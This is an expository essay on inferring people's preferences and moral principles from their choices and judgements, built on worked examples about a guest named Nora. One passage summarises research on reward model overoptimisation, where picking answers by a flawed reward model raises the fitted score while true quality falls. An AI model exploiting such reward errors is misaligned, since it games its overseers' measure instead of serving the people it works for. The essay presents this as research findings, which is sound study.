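In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a large language model, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did. They then tested it on tasks increasingly unlike the training data: a familiar task with a new cover story, a task with a changed structure, and a kind of task that the training experiments hadn't included. They report that the model generalised in all three cases.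 This is good evidence that flexible models can work outside their training data. But it is hard to know how unfamiliar the new tasks were, because the underlying language model had already learned from an enormous amount of text, which may have described similar experiments.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) measures how closely models reproduce people's play in economic games. It compares four specialised decision models with ten versions of general language models, using the distance between the distribution of a model's choices and that of people's choices. The decision models came significantly closer in 39 of the 40 pairings, and the remaining pairing showed no significant difference. But matching a distribution is easier than the host's task, because a model can reproduce a 70–30 split between two dishes without being able to predict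 which one Nora will take.

### Two scoops of ice cream

An analyst can predict choices among unfamiliar alternatives only through the features that describe them. In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden forecast demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's new rapid transit system, an example Andrews and colleagues mention in the 2023 version of their paper. We can use commuters' past choices to predict demand for a new train only if we describe it by features it shares with existing options, such as its fare, its travel time and the walk to the station. We can then infer from those choices how commuters respond to each feature. The forecast depends on whether the list of features is complete and on how they combine.

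The second problem affects one proposal for inferring a utility function over everything, which is to measure the utilities of a modest set of elementary outcomes and add them up for larger combinations. Suppose Nora's utility is 3 for a scoop of vanilla, 4 for a scoop of chocolate and 0 for no ice cream. The proposal would then assign a utility of 7 to one scoop of each.

Critics reply that this confuses two kinds of combination. Under expected utility, an even chance of vanilla or chocolate is worth 3.5, the average of the two. That rule applies to getting one or the other with some probability, not to getting both. Nora may want the second scoop less after having the first, so perhaps both together are worth 5.

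A defender of the weighted sum can argue that the problem is how the alternatives are described, not the addition. An *embedding* represents each alternative as a list of numbers, and a good one needn't represent "vanilla and chocolate" as the sum of "vanilla" and "chocolate". If the host adds a feature for having more than one scoop, with a weight of −2, then 3 + 4 − 2 gives the right answer, and the utility function is again a weighted sum of features.

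This reply is correct but shows less than it seems to. Every utility function is a weighted sum under some description, because the description could consist of a single number, the utility itself. The host needs a way to find a suitable embedding before he knows Nora's utilities. An embedding built from how people use words will put similar phrases close together, but there is no reason to expect her utility to be a weighted sum of its coordinates. If he builds the embedding from her choices, he has to solve the original problem to get it.

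He might build the embedding from other people's choices and use Nora's only to set the weights. People disagree about flavours, but most probably want a second scoop less than the first, so he could borrow that general pattern and learn her tastes from a few choices. Like a prior based on earlier guests, this works as long as Nora shares the patterns he borrows.

He could also assume less, but he would soon need many more numbers. With ten flavours, simple addition needs ten. An adjustment for every pair of flavours brings the total to 55, and a separate number for every possible combination brings it to 1,023. With a separate number for every combination he could represent any preference, but he would learn nothing about vanilla and mint from her choice of vanilla and chocolate.

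A missing feature can also make one preference look like two. Liang adapts an old example about restaurants in her paper on inconsistent choices. Diners usually prefer dishes that are easy to prepare. If the menu includes frog legs, they infer that the chef is skilled and prefer the difficult dishes, though they never order the frog legs. When there are ten main dishes and diners make occasional errors, the best single ranking explains about 47 per cent of their choices, and two rankings explain about 93 per cent. Nora's host would do better to describe each alternative as a dish *from a particular kind of chef*. A single ranking could then cover both kinds of restaurant, and he could apply it to a new restaurant if he could judge the chef.

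### One person, six financial decisions

A person may not have one utility function that covers different parts of life. Liran Einav and colleagues studied this in *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012), using employees' decisions about five kinds of insurance and one retirement investment. Liang reports that just over 30 per cent of the employees made choices that fitted a common risk preference across all six.

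For the remaining 70 per cent or so, a function fitted to one decision would mispredict at least one of the others. That doesn't prove that these people have several risk preferences, since they may have misjudged some of the risks or left an old insurance plan in place. Some people in the consistent group may also have made choices that fitted a single preference by chance, since six decisions are a fairly weak test.

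A fitted function can be informative about unfamiliar alternatives even if it doesn't carry over exactly. Einav and colleagues found that people who chose more cautiously in one kind of insurance tended to do so in others, but the link between insurance and investment choices was considerably weaker. So if the host knows that Nora buys a lot of health insurance, he can guess that she is more likely than most people to buy dental insurance, but he can be much less sure about how she invests her pension.

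*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) turns this into a prediction test. Each participant chooses between paired options in several lists, and the data record the row where they switch from one side to the other. The test hides all of a person's answers in one economic domain, and a model must predict them from the person's answers in the other domains, some background information, a description of the hidden tasks, and the records of other participants.

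In the paper, a predictor is unified if it uses the same procedure for every domain and the person's visible choices improve its forecasts for the hidden domain. This is a weaker condition than having one utility function. For example, careful people might both insure heavily and save a lot, so one behaviour would help predict the other without a common formula for both. The paper therefore also includes a stricter test, which requires a single index of choice across all the domains.

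### When two good guides stop agreeing

Suppose the creamier drinks in the host's kitchen are also the sweeter ones. Cocoa has the most cream and sugar, tea has a little of each, and coffee comes black. Nora ranks them in that order. "The sweeter the better" and "the creamier the better" both fit her ranking, and the host could rely on either rule for years. At the restaurant, though, he would order her a glass of sugar syrup if he followed the first rule and a glass of double cream if he followed the second.

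Scott Alexander described this pattern in a 2018 essay, *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. People with a strong grip usually have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arms. Alexander applies the same idea to concepts such as happiness. Life satisfaction and frequent positive emotion usually go together, so in everyday conversation we don't need to say which one we mean. But the countries that rank highest in life satisfaction are not those that rank highest in positive emotion, and the everyday meaning of "happiness" doesn't determine which of them are happiest.

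The gap grows with the number of drinks searched. Suppose two measures of how good a drink is both follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. A drink that scores z on the first measure then scores 0.8z on the second, on average. The best of 100 drinks by either measure scores about 2.5 on that measure, and the best of a million scores about 4.9. If Nora cares about the second measure but the host chooses by the first, her drink scores about 2.0 on the second measure in the small search and 3.9 in the large one, so she loses about 0.5 and 1.0 respectively.

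Alexander compares moral theories to BART lines that share the same track for a stretch. It doesn't matter which train you board if you are only going a few stops, but after the lines divide, one train ends up in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, moral theories mostly agree about everyday conduct but disagree wildly about what a perfect world would look like.

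The disagreement about Nora's drinks may be easy to settle, because she could taste a sweet drink without cream, which would separate the two functions. Alexander makes the more troubling suggestion that extreme cases may have no answer, because our values took shape in ordinary ones. Then neither function is the true one, and Nora might well dislike both the syrup and the cream. The host would be extending her preference to cases where she doesn't yet have one.

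### Searching for the highest score

So far the host has mostly used his function to predict. Its errors do more harm when he uses it to choose, because picking the option with the highest score tends to favor options the function overrates.

Suppose the restaurant has 100 drinks that Nora would like equally well. The host's estimate of each one's utility is off by an independent error, drawn from a standard normal distribution. His estimates are right on average for a drink that someone else picks. But if he orders the drink with the highest estimate, he picks the one with the largest upward error, which is about 2.5 on average. With 10 drinks it would be 1.5, and with 10,000 almost 3.9. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*.

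Here the mistake doesn't hurt Nora, since all the drinks are equally good. If their true utilities also varied, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate among 100 drinks would be about 3.5 above the average, but the drink itself would be only about 1.8 better than average. Searching would still help her, but about half as much as the host expects.

The search does more harm when some estimates are much worse than others. Suppose 90 of the 100 drinks resemble ones Nora has had before, and the host's errors for these have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 10 are strange to him, and his errors for them have a standard deviation of 3. Each strange drink is also worse by 2 units of utility, but he doesn't know this. He would still order a strange one about 78 per cent of the time. With the same proportions, he would do so 18 per cent of the time on a menu of 10 drinks and almost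 always on a menu of 1,000.

A test on random drinks would give the host little warning, because his typical error (the root mean square) is 1.1 here, compared with 1 in the example where all the errors were alike. But searching for the highest score leads him to the unfamiliar drinks, where his function is least reliable, and he does worse as the menu gets longer.

Developers of AI systems have run into the same problem. They fit a *reward model*, which works like a utility function, to people's comparisons of a system's answers, and then adjust the system to produce answers with high scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when this adjustment goes too far. They replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model so that they could look up the true score. They fitted smaller reward models to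 the gold model's comparisons and searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly.

One way to search is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest fitted score. As n grew, the fitted score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. They described the change in the gold score with the formula

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the fitted reward model. The quantity d measures how far the selection has moved the system from its original behaviour. For the best of n answers,

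d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for instance, the gold score would peak at d = 2, with about 150 answers to choose from, and return to its starting value at d = 4, with about 24 million. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem.

Random errors of equal size can't explain the fall. If true scores and errors both followed normal distributions, the best of n answers would keep improving as n grew, though more slowly than its fitted score. It seems more likely that, as with the strange drinks, the errors are largest among alternatives that are also worse. Because the experiment used an artificial judge, we can't tell from it how many answers it takes before real people start to like the results less.

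More recently, Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) supported the basic finding in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proving that choosing the top-scoring of n answers with an imperfect reward model can make the results worse when n is large. The method's best performance depends on how readily the original system produces good answers. They also proved that a more cautious selection rule avoids the decline, so that extra answers do no harm.

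## Choosing which questions to ask and acting on what remains unknown

At the restaurant, the host could learn only from the choices he happened to see. Before Nora's next visit, he can ask her questions, and he wants to learn as much as he can from a few. He has four ideas for an evening together: a concert, a film, a walk and a game of cards.

### The textbook recipe

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory, described a way to measure a person's utilities. An interviewer lists the outcomes, sorts them from worst to best, and compares each one in the middle with lotteries between the best and the worst.

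Sorting N outcomes takes about N log₂ N comparisons, fewer than asking about every pair, because many of the answers follow from transitivity. The host begins with concert against cards and film against walk. Nora picks the concert and the film. He then merges the two pairs by repeatedly comparing the best outcome left in each. She takes the concert over the film, the film over cards, and the walk over cards. These five answers give him the whole ranking: concert, film, walk, cards.

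He sets the utility of the concert at 1 and of cards at 0. To find the film's utility, he offers Nora a choice between the film for certain and a lottery that gives her the concert with probability p and cards otherwise. The lottery's utility is p, so the film's utility is the value of p at which she likes both equally. Suppose this is 0.8. She takes the film when p is 0.5 or 0.75, and the lottery when p is 0.875 or 0.8125. These four answers show that the film's utility is between 0.75 and 0.8125. He asks four more questions to estimate the walk's utility, which makes 13 in all.

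The recipe is sensitive to mistakes. Suppose Nora mistakenly picks cards over the concert on the first question. She then truthfully says she prefers both the film and the walk to cards, so the host puts the concert last, below cards, and never asks about it again. A mistake in the lottery stage is nearly as bad. If she wrongly takes the lottery when p is 0.5, he tries only smaller values from then on, and the film can't score above 0.5. If she errs on 5 per cent of questions, the chance of at least one mistake in 13 questions is 49 per cent.

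The procedure is also exhausting. Ranking a thousand outcomes takes about 10,000 comparisons, or 28 hours at ten seconds each, before the host asks the first lottery question. He can avoid most of these comparisons by finding only the best and worst outcomes, which takes about 1,500, because the answers to the lottery questions will rank the rest. But he then has about 4,000 lottery questions to ask, and tired people make more mistakes.

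He also can't realistically list every outcome. An evening might combine a walk with a concert, and Nora's favourite might be something neither of them has thought of. The recipe assigns no utility to outcomes missing from the list.

Even careful answers mislead him if Nora misjudges probabilities. If she treats a 90 per cent chance as 80 per cent, he will value a film at 0.9 when it is worth 0.8 to her. When the prizes are money, the *trade-off method* avoids this error. Suppose Nora finds an even chance of 100 or 25 as good as an even chance of 225 or 0, and an even chance of 225 or 25 as good as an even chance of 400 or 0. In both comparisons, an increase in the larger prize makes up for the same drop from 25 to 0 in the smaller one. So the steps from 100 to 225 and from 225 to 400 are worth the same to her, however she weighs an even chance. But the second question uses her answer to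 the first, so an early mistake carries over into later questions.

### Letting each answer choose the next question

An *adaptive* method allows for mistakes from the start. The host keeps a probability for each candidate utility function, beginning with a prior, and then repeats three steps:

1. For every question he could ask, he works out how likely each answer is and how much it would change his probabilities.
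2. He asks the question with the largest expected change.
3. He updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule.

He stops after a fixed number of questions, or when his estimate is precise enough. A common measure of the expected change is

expected information = Σₖ Σₐ pₖ lₖ(a) log₂( lₖ(a) / Σⱼ pⱼ lⱼ(a) ),

where pₖ is the current probability of candidate k, and lₖ(a) is the probability that a person with utility function k gives answer a.

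Suppose the film's utility could be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, all equally likely, and Nora errs 10 per cent of the time. Offering her a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of the concert splits the four values evenly and has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. A 30 per cent chance separates only 0.2 from the rest, and the expected gain is 0.41 bits. With a 90 per cent chance, she should prefer the lottery whichever value is correct, so the host would learn nothing from her choice. He starts with the 50 per cent lottery, and Nora, whose true utility for the film is 0.8, takes it by mistake.

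| Chance of the concert | Nora takes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | – | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | The lottery (a slip) | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | The film | 8% | 75% | 8% | 8% |
| 50% | The film | 4% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 50% | The film | 1% | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 70% | The film | 0% | 1% | 10% | 89% |

After the slip, the true value still has a 5 per cent probability, and four correct answers are enough to recover it. This works only if her errors are independent, so it does not protect against systematic mistakes.

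### Twenty questions about losses

Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, used this approach to measure how people feel about risks and losses. They call it dynamically optimised sequential experimentation, or DOSE. Their formula gives an amount of money x the utility

x^ρ for a gain, and −λ(−x)^ρ for a loss.

The parameter ρ describes caution about risk, and λ describes how much losses weigh relative to gains. People with λ above 1 are *loss averse*, and those with λ below 1 are *loss tolerant*. If ρ is 1, someone accepts an even chance of winning 10 dollars or losing 12 only if λ is below 0.83. Choices follow the logistic model, with a third parameter for how consistently the person chooses.

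Chapman and colleagues used the answers of 120 students who had each answered the same 140 questions in earlier experiments, and let DOSE choose the order of the questions. Twenty chosen questions were about as informative as 50 random ones. After 20 questions, the estimates differed from those based on all 140 answers by an average of 12 per cent, compared with 21 to 22 per cent for a random order. Both sets of estimates use the same formula, so the test measures how quickly they converge but not whether the formula is right.

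For *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (2024), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues put 20 questions to a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Every lottery gave an even chance of two outcomes, and each question included an amount of zero to keep the arithmetic easy. The prior for λ ran from 0.1 to 4.5 and averaged 2.3, so it favoured loss aversion. Even so, 57 per cent of the adults were estimated to be loss tolerant, compared with 32 per cent of 437 students. Economists had predicted that 30 per cent of the adults would accept the bet of 10 dollars against 12, but 60 per cent did.

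Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues used survey software that couldn't calculate the next question while people waited, so they simulated answers and mapped out the question sequences in advance (*Online Appendix for “Looming Large or Seeming Small?”*). They used a coarse prior for this step because a fine one would have meant more than 500,000 routes through the survey. They then estimated the parameters from the real answers with a finer prior.

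Adaptive questions also give people a reason to misstate their preferences. Someone who expects each offer to depend on their last answer might reject a good offer in the hope of getting a better one later. Chapman and colleagues cite a study in which even very sophisticated participants didn't seem to do this after the researchers told them they could.

### If the formula is wrong

The host uses the formula to choose his questions, but he can fit a different one to the same answers afterwards. Chapman and colleagues argue that the questions remain informative, though no longer the best possible. In the later study, they let caution differ between gains and losses and still found far more loss tolerance than earlier studies of students had. Close to two thirds of the adults in their main sample also accepted at least one bet that loses money on average, which is evidence of loss tolerance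 that doesn't depend on a formula.

Fitting a new formula to existing answers can't make up for questions that nobody asked. In an earlier survey by Hans-Martin von Gaudecker and colleagues, none of the 56 lotteries had a negative average payoff, so people had little opportunity to reveal a strong tolerance of losses. The median λ from that survey ranges from 0.12 to 4.47, depending on the assumed formula. DOSE's lotteries all used even chances, so no new formula will show how the same people treat a chance of one in ten.

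A prior can also rule out the truth before the first question. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) applies an adaptive method to baskets of goods. The person reports how strongly she prefers one basket to another, and the utility of a basket with quantities z₁ to z_K is

U(z) = (α₁z₁^ρ + … + α_K z_K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The α's are the weights of the goods, and here ρ describes how easily one good replaces another. The prior on ρ is uniform between 0 and 1. Goods that are useful only in fixed proportions need a very large negative ρ, which this prior rules out, so no number of questions would lead to the right function for someone who wants such goods.

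### Learning from uncertain decisions

Sometimes the host can learn from lotteries that nobody designed. Every morning Nora decides whether to take an umbrella. Like nearly everyone, she takes it if it will certainly rain and leaves it at home if it certainly won't. The host therefore learns more about how much she minds getting wet from what she does when rain is uncertain.

Suppose her loss is c from carrying the umbrella on a dry day and 1 − c from getting wet. (Only the ratio matters, so the two can add up to 1.) When the chance of rain is q, her expected loss is (1 − q)c if she takes the umbrella and q(1 − c) if she leaves it, so she does best to take it whenever q is at least c. If she takes it at 30 per cent but not at 20, then c lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and getting wet is between 2.3 and 4 times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella on a dry day.

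Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), worked out how many such decisions an observer needs. To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how often q falls close to the person's threshold. If all chances of rain are equally common, p_c is 1, and with ε and δ both at 0.05 the host needs 74 mornings. If chances near her threshold are a tenth as common, he needs 738. In a climate where the forecast is always 0 or 100 per cent, p_c is 0 and no number of mornings is enough. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

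Uncertainty makes Nora's preferences easier to infer here, though researchers had expected it to make inference harder. The probability of rain changes each day, so her daily choices can replace those in the lottery recipe. But both Nora and the observer have to know the probabilities. If she reads a forecast of 20 per cent as 30, she behaves just like someone who minds rain more. Laidlaw and Russell assume that people minimise expected cost, and leave misjudged probabilities to later work.

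They do allow for some systematic mistakes. Their main example is an emergency room doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Suppose she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can work out the chance of a heart attack from those two measurements, and the same formula then gives the number of decisions he must observe. If he doesn't know which measurements she ignores, he needs a further technical condition, and halving ε roughly quadruples the number of decisions instead of doubling it. If he knows only that her decisions are close to the best possible, he can't determine c even with unlimited data.

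### Ordering dinner without knowing the function

However well the host chooses his questions, several utility functions will usually still fit. He may not have to pick one.

Suppose he scores dishes for spiciness and creaminess, and assumes that Nora's utility is

w × spiciness + (1 − w) × creaminess

for some weight w between 0 and 1. She once chose a dish scoring 6 for spice and 4 for cream over one scoring 2 and 6, which implies that w is at least 1/3. She also chose the dish scoring 2 and 6 over one scoring 4 and 2, so w is at most 2/3. Four dishes are on tonight's menu, including laksa, a spicy coconut noodle soup.

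| Dish | Spice | Cream | Utility if w = 1/3 | Utility if w = 2/3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Risotto | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Laksa | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Leek soup | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

*Robust ordinal regression* keeps every function in the family that fits her choices. A preference is *necessary* if it holds under all of them and *possible* if it holds under at least one. Utilities are linear in w, so the host only has to check the two ends of its range. Risotto and laksa both beat leek soup at each end, so these two preferences are necessary. All the other comparisons can go either way. Comparisons between bundles that Nora never bought were also divided into settled and open ones, but here the division depends more on the assumed family of functions. If her true function isn't a weighted sum of spice and cream, a "necessary" preference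 can be false.

The host has ruled out the soup but still has three dishes to choose from. He can choose one using *minimax regret*. A dish's regret under a given w is how far its utility falls short of the best dish's. If w is 1/3, for example, risotto is best with a utility of 8, so curry, with 4, has a regret of 4. The host finds each dish's largest regret over the remaining values of w, then orders the dish whose largest regret is smallest. That dish is the laksa, whose regret is at most 3.

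The laksa isn't Nora's favourite under any value of w. At w = 1/2 it scores 5.5, while curry and risotto both score 6. A host who thought all the remaining values equally likely and wanted the highest expected utility would therefore order curry or risotto. Minimax regret suits someone who has no idea which values are likely, or who cares most about avoiding a bad mistake.

Unlike robust ordinal regression, minimax regret also requires a common scale for the candidate utility functions. If the host doubled all the utilities at w = 2/3, the ranking of the dishes there would stay the same, but the largest regret would rise to 8 for risotto and 6 for laksa. It would still be 4 for curry, so he would order the curry.

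He could also text Nora to ask whether she prefers curry or risotto. If she says curry, w is at least 1/2, and curry is the best dish on the menu for every remaining value. If she says risotto, then risotto is the best dish for every remaining value. Either answer reduces the largest regret to zero, so the host doesn't need to know more for tonight's dinner, even though half the range of w is still open.

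### Do the questions create the answers?

All these methods assume that Nora has a preference before the host asks. On the rival view, she often makes one up on the spot from whatever the question puts in front of her. Classic evidence for this view comes from *"Coherent arbitrariness"* (2003), in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay. They argued that people's valuations can be orderly relative to one another even if the starting point is arbitrary. If so, consistent answers don't show that the preference existed beforehand.

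The form of the question may matter too. *Context matters* compares four ways of measuring risk aversion in 96 people, including lists of paired lotteries, single choices between pairs, and questions about how to divide money. According to the paper, the method may influence the result, and nobody can say which method is best because people's true risk aversion is unknown.

One reply is the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. If so, early answers are poor evidence and later ones are better. Another reply is to check whether people's answers stay stable over time. When Chapman and colleagues repeated a ten-question version of DOSE about six months later, the two estimates of λ had a correlation of 0.38. Of the people classified as loss tolerant the first time, 71 per cent were classified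 that way again, compared with about half expected by chance. Loss-tolerant people were also more likely to have gambled recently and, after adjusting for total wealth, kept more of their savings in shares.

The link between survey preferences and gambling is some evidence that people didn't invent those preferences during the survey, but it is weak, with correlations of around 0.1. A correlation of 0.38 is also low enough that people could have made up many of their answers at the time. Asking the same kind of question twice can also distort the answers in the same way both times.

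Adaptive methods are especially prone to this problem because the first answer affects every later question. The host can test for it by starting with a 70 per cent chance of the concert on another day, instead of 50. If the film's utility comes out higher whenever he starts higher, the results span a range within which the answer depends on his starting point, and he should treat every value in that range as still possible when he plans the evening.

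## Fitting moral principles to judgements about cases

So far the host has wanted to know what Nora prefers. Suppose he now wants to know what anyone ought to do, and asks her to judge some cases. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Nora says he may divert it. In a second case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path, and she says this would be wrong. She also says a doctor may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five sick ones.

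Philosophers look for principles that fit such verdicts. "Save as many lives as possible" fits the first but contradicts the other two, while adding "but never by using someone's body" makes it fit all three. Here the cases are the positions along the x-axis, the verdicts are the data points and the principle is the curve. A principle can overfit just as a polynomial can, because one can always add another exception to match another verdict.

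### How a judgement differs from a choice

Nora's choice of tea is evidence about her preferences, but most philosophers treat her verdict that pushing the man is wrong as evidence about whether pushing him is wrong. Two guests who choose different drinks may have different tastes, but if they give opposite verdicts on the same act, at least one is mistaken, unless what is right differs from person to person. The host can therefore pool all his guests' verdicts and fit one set of principles to them.

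People also take verdicts back. Nora can't undo last week's purchase, but she may withdraw a verdict once she sees that it conflicts with a principle she finds convincing. The philosopher John Rawls used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state someone reaches by adjusting both principles and verdicts until they agree.

The biggest difference is that the host can test whether a principle predicts Nora's next verdict, but he can check whether that verdict is right only by comparing it with more verdicts.

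### Hanson's argument for simple principles

The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, described reflective equilibrium as a kind of Bayesian curve fitting. It requires a prior, which covers every reason for favouring a principle other than verdicts about cases, and a model of how verdicts go wrong. This explains how two people with the same verdicts can reach very different conclusions. Someone who expects large errors and initially favours simple principles will keep those principles and give up many verdicts, while someone who expects few errors and has no particular preference for simplicity will keep nearly every verdict.

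In a blog post, *Minimal Morality* (2009), Hanson used the comparison to argue for a very simple ethics. His argument has three premises:

1. Judgements about cases are evidence of what is right or good.
2. They contain a lot of error.
3. The noisier the data, the simpler the curve one should fit.

Hanson concludes that a few simple principles should override many of our judgements. If the errors in those judgements are very large, we should trust only the simplest pattern in the data. The simplest pattern, he thinks, is that it's usually good for people to get what they want, if nobody else minds. His examples include picking up a dropped pencil and skipping a boring magazine article.

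A small calculation illustrates the third premise. Suppose Nora judges 20 cases. A plain principle and a rival with extra exceptions disagree about three of them, and Nora agrees with the rival each time. Before hearing her verdicts, the host thought the plain principle was 100 times as likely as the rival. If 10 per cent of her verdicts are wrong at random, each of the three favours the rival by 9 to 1. Together they favour it by 729 to 1, which is enough to overcome his prior. If 30 per cent are wrong, the three together favour the rival by only about 13 to 1, and he should keep the plain principle.

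### Testing the premises

The first premise is hard to give up completely, because Hanson's own principle rests on verdicts about cases. But it can be weakened. One reader of his post asked whether the pencil is a moral case at all. If it isn't, our confidence that picking it up is fine is weak evidence about what to do when people's interests conflict.

For the second premise, *Minimal Morality* points out that moral verdicts depend on how someone describes a case and vary within and between cultures. Disagreement sets a minimum on the error rate. If guests split 70 to 30 on a question with one right answer, at least 30 per cent of them are wrong. But even if they all agreed, they could all be wrong.

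Some researchers, including Peter Railton, argue that our intuitions are better than this suggests because they come from sophisticated learning systems. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that they do, but argues that philosophers who rely on their intuitions must still explain why those particular ones are trustworthy. That seems right, because a good learning system can still learn the wrong thing from the society around it.

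Error rates probably also differ from case to case. In *Caplan-Hanson Debate Redux?*, the economist Bryan Caplan wants moral reasoning to start from clear, concrete cases and generalise cautiously. One of his cases is that it would be wrong for him to walk over and punch Hanson. If such verdicts are almost never wrong, a principle that contradicts one of them is probably wrong, however simple it is.

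The third premise holds for a fixed amount of data. Suppose Nora judges 200 cases instead of 20, still with 30 per cent errors. The two principles now disagree about 30 cases, and she sides with the exceptions in 21 of them. That is evidence of about 26,000 to 1 for the more complicated principle, so the host should adopt it despite the noise. How simple a principle he should accept therefore depends on both the number of verdicts and their error rate.

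Even if all three premises are true, they don't directly imply Hanson's ethics. In *Hanson on Morality* (2009), Caplan objected that everything depends on the word "usually", because the principle doesn't say when it is *not* fine to do what you want. Hanson replied that he was talking about how good outcomes are, and was setting aside which actions are right. On his view, an outcome is better if someone gets more of what they want while everyone else gets just as much as before. These wants include wanting other people's wishes to be frustrated.

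Even with that clarification, the pattern covers only cases where one person gains and nobody loses. If Nora gains and Omar loses, it doesn't determine how to weigh her gain against his loss, because any positive weights would fit the pencil and magazine cases. Hanson fills this gap with economic efficiency, which measures wants by what people would pay. This extrapolates from easy cases to cases of conflict, and the easy cases can't show whether the extrapolation is right. He does have some evidence from harder cases. People defend rules against lying or killing by saying that everyone gets more of what they want if others follow the rules, and they make exceptions where a rule would stop many people from getting what they want.

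Simple principles can also be hard to apply. To follow "Give people what they want", someone has to decide whether Nora wants the coffee she reached for or the tea she meant to take. They can easily get this wrong, or rationalise what they had already decided to do.

### Averaging over similar cases

Another reply to Hanson is that although verdicts are noisy, the remedy doesn't have to be a simple formula. Statisticians also use *nonparametric* methods, which don't assume a particular shape for the curve. The best-known example is *nearest neighbours*, which predicts the value at a new point by averaging the values at, say, the ten closest points. It assumes only that similar cases have similar answers.

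Suppose Nora rates how wrong various broken promises are, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If ten of the promises are almost alike, averaging her ratings of them reduces the error to about 0.3, without requiring a general theory of promising. Equality before the law works in a similar way. Laws can be long and complicated, but they have to treat similar cases alike, which stops judges from favouring their friends by tailoring each decision to the person in front of them.

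The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. A killing in self-defence may closely resemble a murder in time, place and weapon, but averaging the judgements about them would be a mistake. The host already needs some moral view to know which features make cases similar. The method also extrapolates poorly to unfamiliar cases, as the random forest does with unfamiliar lotteries.

Hanson answered by asking how much information the verdicts contain. A billion very noisy data points might hold only as much information as a thousand clear ones. The analyst could then use a formula with about a thousand parameters, or average about a million neighbouring points at a time. If the billion points held only as much as ten clear ones, the analyst could use a formula with ten parameters, or average a hundred million points at a time. Hanson thought a formula was better here because people can remember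 it, explain it and check whether others are following it, and much of morality consists of rules that people enforce on one another.

Nobody knows how many clear data points our verdicts amount to. But the number may be much lower than the number of verdicts, because people share upbringings and read the same books. If the errors in any two verdicts have a correlation of ρ, then n verdicts are worth

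n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand verdicts are worth about 9.9, and no number of verdicts is ever worth more than ten. This favours Hanson's side of the argument, but it also exposes a problem that his own remedy doesn't solve.

### Errors that lean one way

Suppose everyone the host asks underrates how much we owe to strangers abroad by 3 points on a ten-point scale, and that individual verdicts also vary around this shared error with a standard deviation of 2. The expected squared error of an average of n verdicts is

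3² + 2²/n.

This is 13 for a single verdict, 9.4 for an average of ten and 9.004 for an average of a thousand. Averaging shrinks the second term but not the first. Fitting a simpler curve doesn't help either. If every point is 3 too low, the best straight line through them is also 3 too low. The points may still lie very close to that line, in which case the host will be confident in a wrong answer.

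Cass Sunstein argues in *Moral heuristics* (2005) that people use moral short-cuts that generally work well but also lead to systematic errors. Self-interest is another source of error. Slaveholders who sincerely believed that slaves couldn't manage freedom would have agreed with one another, and a simple principle would have fitted their verdicts.

A shared error that affects only some kinds of case is easier to deal with. In his 2002 paper, Hanson proposes giving less weight to judgements about the suspect cases and extending principles fitted to the other cases to cover them. He suspects error when a verdict has an accidental origin, so that we might easily have come to think something else, or when it reflects a hidden bias towards oneself or one's own group.

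Hanson finds both in our verdicts about health care. On his account, our ancestors cared for the sick partly to show loyalty to allies, and health care took on that role because it happened to be a rare and large demand on resources. People still say they buy care for relatives to make them healthier, yet they do little to find out how good the care is. He concludes that we should judge health policy by principles that fit our verdicts in other areas.

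This can correct a shared bias, but only with a theory of where the verdicts came from, which requires information from outside them. Hanson's theory is his own, and he says that no account of the origins of health behaviour is widely accepted. If health really is special, his method would smooth away a real feature of the curve. He is more cautious here than in the later blog post, saying that distrusting many intuitions "might, but need not" lead us to something as simple as utilitarianism.

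### Moral models and Kant on marriage

In *Moral Overfitting*, Audrey Powers (2025) asks what ethics can learn from how scientists build models. She distinguishes a moral *model* from a moral *law*. A law, on the usual view, has no exceptions and helps to make acts right or wrong. A model takes a description of a case and predicts whether the act is right or wrong. It can simplify and even be false in places, as many useful scientific models are. For example, someone who believes that the right act is whatever actually turns out best can't see the future, so she may use "do what you can foresee will be best" as a model of that law.

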